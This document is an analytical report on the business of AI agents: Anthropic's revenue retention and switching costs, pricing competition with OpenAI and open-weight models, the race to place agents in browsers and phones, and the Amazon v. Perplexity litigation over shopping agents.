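There are few good studies of agents in these fields. Demirer and colleagues list earlier studies of AI in law, consulting and customer support, most of which found productivity gains of 15–50%. But those studies mainly tested chatbots that helped a person with one task, so their results may not apply to an agent that does the whole job.

Tests of office work have limits too. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two others, GDPval and APEX-Agents, which include tasks from finance and law, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A financial analyst often has to find out what a client wants and which figures to trust before starting, whereas the benchmark tasks come with most of that information. The Remote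 Labor Index also leaves out customer service, because it excludes work that involves direct contact with clients.

Companies pay an average of less than $75 a month per Claude Enterprise user who doesn't use Claude Code. This suggests that most office workers haven't yet found much work for agents, although reading and writing documents may need fewer tokens than repairing software. Anthropic claims in its prospectus, which Rijo quotes, that people took up its office agent Cowork faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage. The company also presents a case study in which NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. The claim and the case study both come from the vendor, and neither compares what customers gained with what they paid.

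Customer service could be the next field to produce solid evidence, because companies there handle thousands of similar requests and already record how long each one takes. They could assign requests at random to agents or people and compare the full cost, including repeat calls and refunds. A law firm with a few dozen very different cases a year would find such a trial much harder to run.

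## Whether customers stay when rivals cut prices

Anthropic's business customers spend far more than they did a year ago, but few have promised to keep doing so. Many of them also buy from OpenAI, so they can move work there without finding a new supplier.

### What 900% retention measures

Net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, can be high even when many of them leave. Suppose ten customers each paid $100,000, for a total of $1 million. A year later two have left, seven pay $1 million each and one pays $2 million. The total is $9 million and retention is 900%, the same as Anthropic's. Gross revenue retention, a stricter measure, counts each customer for no more than it paid a year ago, and would be 80% in this example.

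Anthropic's 900% figure leaves out individual Pro and Max subscribers. According to GeekPark, the prospectus says that fixed-price subscriptions don't reflect the rises and falls in spending that the measure is meant to capture. That's reasonable, because a person on a $20 plan can't gradually spend nine times as much. But the figure also leaves out cancellations by these subscribers, who can cancel in a minute.

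The retention figure can also hide recent cuts in spending. A customer that paid $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, $12 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9 million in the third has a retention of 900%, even though it just cut its spending by 25%. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so a ninefold rise among existing customers mostly reflects the general boom in agents. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing now, its revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would still be 3.6 times that of a year earlier, so retention would look excellent for months after growth had ended.

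Before Anthropic published its accounts, outsiders expected a much lower figure. In a June 2026 note for PitchBook, Rolfes conservatively estimated retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. He also warned that Anthropic's way of counting sales through cloud companies could make retention look better than it is. If a customer spends $100 through Amazon in both years, retention for that customer is 100%. But if Amazon's cut rises from $10 to $16, Anthropic keeps $84 in the second year, down from $90 in the first.

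### Contracts and large customers

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, equal to about 80% of third-quarter sales, or ten and a half weeks of sales at that quarter's rate. Three months earlier, according to Sacra, the figure was $10.8 billion, or 93% of a quarter's sales. Contracted revenue is therefore growing more slowly than sales.

Contracted revenue excludes customers who pay by the token and have promised no minimum, however much they spend. Low contracted revenue is therefore weak evidence that customers plan to leave. Most supermarket shoppers, for example, come back without a contract. But low contracted revenue does mean that Anthropic's customers can cut their spending quickly.

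Buyers have good reason to avoid long contracts. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios, because any developer could suddenly overtake the rest. Discounts give buyers a reason to commit anyway. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is strict about discounts once a customer has used up the tokens it bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. An Anthropic customer that runs out early can buy a larger package next time or send the extra work to OpenAI.

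Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. The top five's share in the third quarter was 21%. If the same five companies led throughout, they would have supplied about 29% in the first half. Their spending would still have grown each quarter, but more slowly than other customers' spending. The five paid an average of about $700 million each in the third quarter, so any of them could bargain hard over prices.

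Sacra reports that customers who each paid at least $100,000 over the past year supplied 74% of revenue, averaging about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, averaging roughly $230 each.

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analysed payments by clients of Ramp, an expense-software company, and found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If investors stopped funding such companies, many would have to cut their AI spending at the same time. A developer with thousands of large customers could therefore still lose a big part of its revenue at once.

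### What makes it hard to leave

A switching cost is the money, work and risk of moving to another supplier. The table lists four sources of switching costs for agents.

| What holds the customer | Why leaving is costly | What loosens the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Staff have connected the agent to databases, email and code | Shared standards let another agent use the same connections |
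| Stored context | The agent's memory and saved instructions describe the company's work | Staff can copy written instructions to a rival's agent |
| Security approval | A new supplier needs a legal and security review | Cloud companies sell several developers' models under one contract |
| Staff habits | Employees know one agent's commands and typical mistakes | Routing software changes the model without changing what employees see |

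The best-known shared standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. It defines how a program offers its tools and data to an AI system. A company that has connected its customer database through MCP can reuse most of that work with any agent that supports the standard. This helps Anthropic win customers from rivals, but also makes it easier for Anthropic's own customers to leave.

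Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Claude and a rival offers to do the same work for $80,000. Moving would save $20,000 a month, so if it costs $240,000 in new connections, reviews and training, the company needs a year to recover the cost. If standard connections and an existing cloud contract reduce that cost to $40,000, it needs two months. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so the rival's advantage may be gone by the time a customer who needs a year has recovered the cost of moving.

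Rolfes argues that switching costs outlast these leads. He describes Claude Code as deeply embedded in the systems companies use to test software, release it and show they comply with rules, and says it stays in place when the model changes. Microsoft's decision to move most of its engineers off Claude Code is evidence against this, though few other customers have their own coding agent to switch to.

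Companies that build products on AI models often prepare to switch models. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, advertises in *Get Claude for Law* that its customers can use Claude, GPT-5 and other models without committing to one. An Anthropic case study describes how Spellbook chooses between them. Its staff use Anthropic's Fable to write criteria for a good answer, lawyers and other experts check the results, and the team looks for other models that come close. In one test, a model reviews the same contract ten times to measure how consistently it flags problems. Once a company has built such a test, it can evaluate each new release fairly cheaply.

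### Movement between Anthropic and OpenAI

Ramp's payment data is the best public evidence of how many suppliers businesses use. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in its sample paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both companies. That minimum is half of those that bought any AI and nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample.

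Ramp counts any payment for an AI product during the month, in a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so its data don't show how businesses that pay both suppliers divide their spending. Still, these businesses have less to set up when they want to move work from one supplier to the other.

Customers have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) puts Anthropic ahead by 41% to 39% in May, and interprets Ramp's data as showing that businesses readily change models as quality, prices and data rules change. By August, Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) was reporting a shift back towards OpenAI. Both companies had more customers in October than in May, so they were not just taking business from each other.

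In October Anthropic gained customers and OpenAI's share stayed flat, but businesses' spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, a newer rival that makes the Grok models, grew much faster, from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on the two leaders' prices, since it has plenty of computing capacity and is moving from a coding agent to one for general work, much as Anthropic did. One month of growth from a small base is weak evidence for that forecast.

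Model quality probably explains some of the movement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to its models being temporarily weaker relative to rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and a claim that people use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

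### When a supplier enters its customers' market

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to software companies and also sell products that compete with them. *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had released a legal add-on for Cowork that reviews contracts and flags risks. Claude for Legal later competed directly with Spellbook, a contract-review company. Spellbook then moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a November Forbes report cited by Sacra.

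In Anthropic's case study, a Spellbook engineer says that Claude had often been so far ahead that he "pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket". Spellbook's move therefore suggests that a customer can leave for reasons other than quality and price.

But OpenAI also competes with Spellbook. In September it released Astra for Law, a model adapted to legal work (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*). Microsoft released its own legal product in October, and *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) counted it as the fourth AI giant in five months to build up a legal business. Spellbook could punish Anthropic by leaving, but it would have trouble finding a leading supplier that doesn't sell legal products itself.

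A developer that sells both the model and the finished product has a large cost advantage over companies that buy its tokens. Suppose a contract review uses tokens priced at $2.16, costs Anthropic 65 cents to serve and sells for $3. A software company that buys those tokens keeps 84 cents before its other costs, while Anthropic keeps $2.35 if it sells the review itself. Anthropic could charge $2, less than the software company pays for tokens, and still make $1.35.

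Such a price war would also hurt Anthropic. It makes $1.51 on each review by supplying the tokens, but would make only $1.35 by selling the review itself for $2. Cutting the price that far would raise its profit only if it brought in many more reviews. Anthropic would also have to pay for its own salespeople and legal experts, and might frighten customers in other industries. Semafor also asks whether AI developers could make more money by helping companies such as law firms than by competing with them. It quotes Anthropic's Mohiuddin as saying, "We're not trying to be kingmakers and we're not trying to be market replacers."

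Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* also predicts that specialist software will survive. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information and software, fell sharply after Anthropic's announcement. The article says this was probably an overreaction, because most law firms won't build their own critical software and will still want an outside company to check it. This protects companies with trusted data and experts more than it protects companies that add little to the underlying model.

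Coding is the clearest case of a developer overtaking its customers. Claude Code passed Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, told the outlet that a single winner in AI models could "push around and stomp their customers".

A supplier can also cut a customer off. The State of AI reports that in June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was trying to buy, less than five days' notice before reducing its access to Claude. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access that summer, and in January 2026 it blocked engineers at xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's terms bar customers from building products that compete with its services. But more recently, its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity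 to support Claude inside Cursor.

These events give software companies a reason to keep a second supplier even when the first has the best model. After losing Claude, xAI told its staff that it would accept lower productivity for a time and speed up work on its own coding models. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's rivals can't take Kimi K2.5 away because Cursor has already downloaded it.

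### How much volume must make up for a price cut

If the price of a task falls by 40%, a company must sell 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue, because 1 divided by 0.6 is 1.67. It must sell even more to earn the same profit, since each extra task adds computing costs. The table assumes that a task sells for $1 before the cut and costs 30 cents to serve both before and after.

| Price cut | Extra tasks to keep revenue level | Extra tasks to keep gross profit level |
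|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40% | 67% | 133% |
| 50% | 100% | 250% |
| 60% | 150% | 600% |

The last column is less alarming if the developer cuts prices because its own costs have fallen. If both fall by 40%, the task sells for 60 cents and costs 18 cents, and 67% more tasks are enough to maintain gross profit as well as revenue. If the developer cuts its price only to match a rival, it needs a much larger increase in tasks to maintain its gross profit.

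Anthropic passed the revenue test easily in the third quarter. Without the $600 million effect of price cuts and discounts that Nolan reported, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, up 52% instead of 47%. The $600 million is about 3% of that higher figure, so most customers' bills can't have fallen by anything close to 40% for the whole quarter. Opus 5.5 probably came out too late to have its full effect, since Opus 5 was still the Anthropic model near the top of OpenRouter's ranking in mid-August. The fourth quarter will be a harder test, partly because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1.

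OpenAI has been cutting prices at least as aggressively as Anthropic. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 and that both companies cut API prices roughly in half. That figure is too high as a general one for Anthropic, since Opus 5.5 made the checkout fix only 31% cheaper. Fable 5.2 now has the same headline price as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sonnet 5.5 has the same headline price as GPT-6.2 Sol, which suggests that each company considers the other's prices when setting its own.

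Recent evidence on whether higher volume makes up for lower prices is less encouraging. Kharazian found that the average price per token fell by 21% in October, while businesses' total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If those figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29%, barely more than the 27% needed to keep spending level. In Vercel's July figures, customers used 59% more tokens after a price fall, when 16% more would have kept spending level. The two groups of customers differ, and average prices also fall when people choose cheaper models, so this comparison doesn't prove that demand has become less responsive to price.

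Growth in Ramp's data slowed abruptly over the summer. SnipVote reports that spending rose 42% in July and just 1.5% across August and September. Spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), although Kharazian found that it rose again in October. Anthropic could still report 47% growth for the quarter because much of the increase had happened by the end of July, so spending was already higher throughout August and September.

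Ramp's clients may have slowed more than Anthropic's other customers. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or about 7% a month. Anthropic was still growing, though far more slowly than in the spring.

### Open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the strongest open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders in early December. Benchmarks don't measure everything a buyer cares about, and developers can train models to do well on them. But if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI have only about three months to charge extra for each advance before a cheaper model comes close.

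Many companies can't or won't send their data to China, but they can use Chinese models without doing so. Sacra reports that the US company Fireworks hosts Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and offers not to keep any customer data. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so the hosts also compete on price.

Open-weight models have so far taken little of the money businesses spend on AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that their share of business AI use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4%. If both figures cover the same market, closed models earn about five and a half times as much per unit of use as open ones. Menlo Ventures also puts Anthropic's share of business API spending at 55%, up from 40%, and OpenAI's at 31%, up from 27%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic,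 so its figures call for caution, but Ramp's payment data also shows Anthropic in the lead.

Open-weight models may have a small share of spending because buyers keep their most valuable work on the best models. But we would also expect a small share if open-weight models were taking a lot of work from Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company that moves work to a model at a fifth of the price spends much less on that work.

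Customers can also switch to a cheaper model from the same supplier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that some Anthropic customers were using lower-cost alternatives to the company's most powerful model. At current prices, moving the checkout fix from Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 reduces the bill from $3.56 to $1.16, so Anthropic would lose about two thirds of its revenue from that task.

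### Whether models are becoming a commodity

Buyers of a commodity, such as wheat, don't care who made it and choose mainly on price. If models become commodities, competition will push their price down towards the cost of running them, leaving little to pay for training. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-recycling company Mill, made this argument to Axios. He called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating", and said some open models were as good.

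One argument that customers will stay is that errors cost them more than tokens do. In the checkout example, each failed fix costs the employer $90 in a programmer's time. A model at half the price saves $1.08 per fix, but that saving disappears if the model fails 1.2 percentage points more often. Even a free model would cost more overall if it failed 2.5 points more often. Buyers who do this calculation will pay a large premium for a slightly better model, provided they can tell which model is better.

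Spending data mostly supports the reply to the commodity argument for now. Kharazian found that the most capable models, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier, even though many cheaper models were available. Anthropic has also grown faster than OpenAI this year, though it is reportedly less willing to give discounts. Price lists support the commodity argument better, since prices are falling quickly and the two leaders charge almost the same for similar models.

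Buyers' willingness to pay more for fewer errors protects only the developer with the best model, and which developer that is changes often. A buyer who would pay Anthropic double for fewer errors will leave as soon as OpenAI's agent makes fewer. The developer with the best model can therefore charge high prices even if its customers have very little loyalty.

Cheaper models may also gain customers as agents spread beyond programming. Suppose a company earns $1 for each complaint that an agent settles. The best model costs 30 cents per attempt and settles 60 out of 100 complaints, so the company makes $30 after paying for the model. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and settles only 50 makes it $45. Customer service and support accounted for 0.8% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June and 13.3% in October. Engineering teams accounted for 72% in October, but were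 spending less than at their summer peak. Kharazian expects customer-service departments to rely on fast, cheap models instead of the expensive ones that programmers favour.

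## Competition to put agents in browsers, phones and operating systems

Because customers can switch models easily, developers also compete over where people first encounter an agent. Google, Microsoft and Apple have an advantage because they make the browsers and operating systems that other companies' agents have to run on. So far they have used that advantage more to protect their older businesses than to earn new revenue. OpenAI tried to avoid relying on them by making its own browser, but gave it up after nine months.

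### What the owner of a platform controls

An agent asked to reorder printer ink has to open the shop's website, get into the customer's account, find the right cartridge and pay. The company that makes the browser affects all of these steps. It chooses which agent appears when the customer clicks the button at the top of the window, and many people will never look for another. It also decides whether other companies' agents may read pages and click on them. The browser stores cookies, small files that keep the customer signed in, so an agent inside it can use the customer's account without learning the password.

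An agent can instead work in a browser on its developer's servers. The agent can then keep working while the customer's laptop is closed, but the browser starts without the customer's cookies, so the customer has to sign in again or store a password with the developer. A shop may also distrust a login from an unfamiliar data center.

Phones restrict agents more than browsers do. For security, iPhones and Android phones keep apps separate, so an ordinary app can't freely read another app's screen or press its buttons. The company that makes the operating system can give its own agent permissions that it withholds from other companies' agents.

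| Where the agent runs | How it reaches the customer's accounts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In its developer's own browser | Existing sign-ins | The website |
| In an extension to another company's browser | Existing sign-ins | The website or the browser's maker |
| In the phone's operating system | Apps where the customer is signed in | The app, or the system's maker |
| On the developer's servers | A new sign-in or stored password | The website |

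### Browsers

Google has the best position because Chrome is the most widely used browser. In September 2025 it introduced desktop users in the United States to Gemini by giving them Gemini in Chrome, a free feature that answers questions about open pages. In January 2026 it added auto browse, which carries out tasks across several websites, but only for American subscribers to its paid AI Pro and Ultra plans.

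Microsoft launched Copilot Mode in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, as a free experiment in July 2025. That October it began a limited preview in the United States of Actions, which lets Copilot click and fill in forms. Anthropic has no browser, so it built Claude in Chrome as an extension. It started with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and opened the extension to everyone on a paid plan in December.

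Perplexity, which began as an AI search company, built a browser called Comet. At first it was available only to people on a $200 monthly plan and those on a waiting list, but Perplexity made it free in October 2025. The agent was probably expensive to run, but Perplexity had to persuade people to move their passwords, bookmarks and habits to a new browser, and a monthly fee made that harder.

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in the same month. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company announced in July 2026 that it would close Atlas, with a target date of August 9. OpenAI moved Atlas's features into the ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser can sign in to accounts and download files. Agents can also use a separate cloud browser on OpenAI's servers. James Sun of OpenAI said the company had learned from users who "took a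 leap of faith on a new browser".

OpenAI also released a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI宣布关闭AI浏览器Atlas，功能整合至ChatGPT桌面应用及Chrome扩展* (2026), people can use it to ask about a page, summarise it or start a long task. The article concludes that OpenAI now treats the browser as a feature, no longer a destination. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, also sees a change of strategy, not a retreat.

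Both readings are fair, but OpenAI did give up some control. With Atlas it set the default and the permissions itself, whereas its extension can do only what Google's rules for Chrome allow. OpenAI had wanted more control than this. One of its executives testified in April 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if a court forced Google to sell it. Perplexity later offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, but neither company got the chance to buy it.

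It's hard to tell how many people use any of these agents, because Chrome's users and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users include people who have never tried one. The closure of Atlas suggests that having a huge audience for a chatbot doesn't make it easy to win users for a new browser.

### Phones

On Android, Google has been replacing its older Assistant with Gemini. In February 2026 it announced a test in which Gemini operates a few food-delivery, grocery and taxi apps on some new Pixel and Samsung phones. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company was paying Samsung a fixed monthly amount for each device with Gemini installed, plus a share of the app's advertising revenue.

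Apple controls the default assistant on the iPhone but fell behind in building models. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's next models on Gemini, including those for a more personal Siri. Apple kept Siri's name and its place on the phone, so Google supplied the technology without gaining a direct relationship with customers. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

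Since late 2024, Siri has been able to pass some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that Apple paid OpenAI no cash for this. OpenAI got publicity and a chance to sell subscriptions, and it covered the cost of answering the questions.

In December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone priced at 3,499 yuan (about $500). Doubao had system-level permission to see the screen and simulate taps, so it could compare prices in several shopping apps and fill a basket. Within days, some users had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted it in financial apps and some games. Users also reported problems with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps.

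Lack of support from the phone's maker stops most developers. ByteDance had that support but still couldn't get its agent into the apps people use most. The app companies had security reasons to object, because an agent that can tap anything on the screen can also send money. But Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Alibaba also build their own AI assistants, so they had little reason to help a rival's.

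Meta's Muse shows that an agent can spread quickly without any platform's help. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026 as an ordinary mobile app, with a free version and two paid ones that allow more use. It was downloaded more than 730,000 times in five days (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*), and it soon passed ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Downloads don't show how many people kept using it. Meta can also advertise an app cheaply to Facebook and Instagram users, so a start-up with the same agent would have found it much harder to attract as many people.

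### Desktop computers

Windows and macOS restrict outside developers less than phone operating systems do. A programmer can install Claude Code or Codex without asking Microsoft or Apple, and the agent can then read files and run commands with the programmer's permissions. This openness helped coding agents grow into a large business before any operating system included one.

Microsoft started adding its own agents to Windows in late 2025. It began testing Copilot Actions, which works on a user's local files and apps, and described an "agent workspace" where an agent has a separate account and desktop. The user can keep working while the agent runs and can limit its access to folders. Microsoft left the workspace off by default. If it turns the workspace on for everyone, its rules for outside agents will matter a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI.

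On a Mac, an app can see the screen or control other apps only after the user grants each permission in the system's settings. Anthropic released Cowork on the Mac first, and OpenAI has been merging ChatGPT, Codex and what remains of Atlas into one desktop app. Stan describes the merger as part of OpenAI's effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. A single app also gives OpenAI something like a small platform of its own, because customers who open it for coding will find the browser and office tools there too.

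At work, the IT department usually chooses the software, so being the default in Windows matters less than it does at home. However, Microsoft can still add Copilot to contracts that companies have already signed.

### How shops keep agents out

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on September 20, 2026, less than two weeks after its release. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

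Amazon requires agents to identify themselves in their requests, and its first objection to Muse is that it does not. Every browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short text that names the software requesting the page. A shop needs this information to investigate fraud or to slow down an agent that overloads its servers, but it can also use it to block the agent with a single rule. Honest developers can therefore lose access by complying, so few will want to comply unless the shop promises to let their agents in.

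The companies disagree about privacy. Amazon told reporters that Muse appears to capture customers' login details, and it objects that the agent can look through account pages and past orders. Meta says Muse keeps passwords and card numbers in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, checks sensitive actions such as purchases. According to Deutscher, Meta could in theory still reach data in a customer's copy of Muse, but it was testing a version that would prevent this. Amazon's concern about an outside company having access to its customers' accounts was therefore reasonable at the time of the block, even though the customers had chosen to give Muse that access.

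Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly right. A delivery app lists the restaurant's meals on its own pages and takes the order itself. Muse acts for a customer who could place the same order by hand, so it's closer to an assistant who shops with the employer's account. But unlike a human assistant, Muse works for hundreds of thousands of people at once and belongs to Meta, which competes with Amazon for advertising. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

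### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of whether a website can use the law to keep an agent out. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the shop. When the agent used it anyway, Amazon blocked it by its digital fingerprint, the technical traits that distinguish one browser from another. Perplexity then released an update that got round the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and sued in November 2025.

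| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | Amazon sues in federal court in California |
| March 9, 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants a preliminary injunction against Perplexity |
| August 4, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifts the injunction |
| August 18, 2026 | Amazon asks the full court to rehear the case |
| September 10, 2026 | The court turns Amazon down |
| September 21, 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

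Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

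Amazon also alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. The resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and other Chromium browsers also look much like Chrome to a website. Perplexity's refusal to add an identifier, and its update after Amazon's block, are better evidence that it meant to avoid detection.

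Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor. It argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Even if that is true, it doesn't settle the legal question, because a company can enforce a valid right for selfish reasons.

#### The first ruling: the customer's permission wasn't enough

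Judge Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win. Comet's users had allowed the agent into their accounts, but she held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's authorisation, which it didn't have. According to Mondaq, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place. The court held it liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though its users had consented.

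Her order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's systems and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

#### The second ruling: Perplexity never went in

Perplexity argued on appeal that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla also supported Perplexity. It makes the Firefox browser and would have its own concerns if websites could decide which software their visitors use.

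The judges seemed unsure at the hearing. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia. He added that much depended on finding the proper analogy.

The panel decided the case on how Comet works. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the steps. When the user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser then makes the request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

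The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help and Perplexity hadn't accessed it. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The Californian claim was likely to fail for the same reason.

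The panel also weighed the harm to each side. Cooley reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence weak, including the complaint that the agent might not choose the best price or product, and was unconvinced by its security concerns. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, but the panel's ruling stood.

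The panel ruled only on the injunction and sent the case back to Judge Chesney. Some news reports wrongly treated the ruling as the end of the case.

#### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI company to access a website, because it found that Perplexity itself had not accessed the site. An AI company that does access a website itself may still need the website's permission as well as the customer's.

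That could matter a lot for agents that run on their developers' servers. When Comet reorders the ink, the request goes from the customer's laptop to Amazon. If an agent does the same job in a cloud browser, the request comes from the developer's computer. The clicks may be identical, but the developer looks more like Power Ventures. According to TechSpot, Muse runs in Meta's cloud, and OpenAI has a cloud browser too. Both law firms warn that direct contact between a developer's servers and a website could change the result.

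Whether a request comes from the customer's device or the developer's servers is an odd basis for a business. Perplexity's servers determine where Comet should click in either case, and the risk to Amazon's customers depends more on that than on which computer sends the request. The distinction also favours companies that have software on the customer's device, because developers without it have more reason to use their own servers and get less protection when they do.

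Amazon can also rely on contract law, because the panel said in a footnote that it remains free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but cautions that Perplexity may still be in trouble. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, who may now be breaking the rules themselves. If websites enforce such terms strictly, people could unknowingly get into legal trouble for ordinary browsing. But a shop also needs some way to keep hostile software out.

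A company can win on a contract claim even when a hacking claim fails, as LinkedIn did against the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles didn't break the CFAA. Ropes & Gray notes that the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A contract claim would be less straightforward for Amazon if only its customers, and not Perplexity, agreed to the terms. Suing or suspending those customers would punish people who were trying to buy something.

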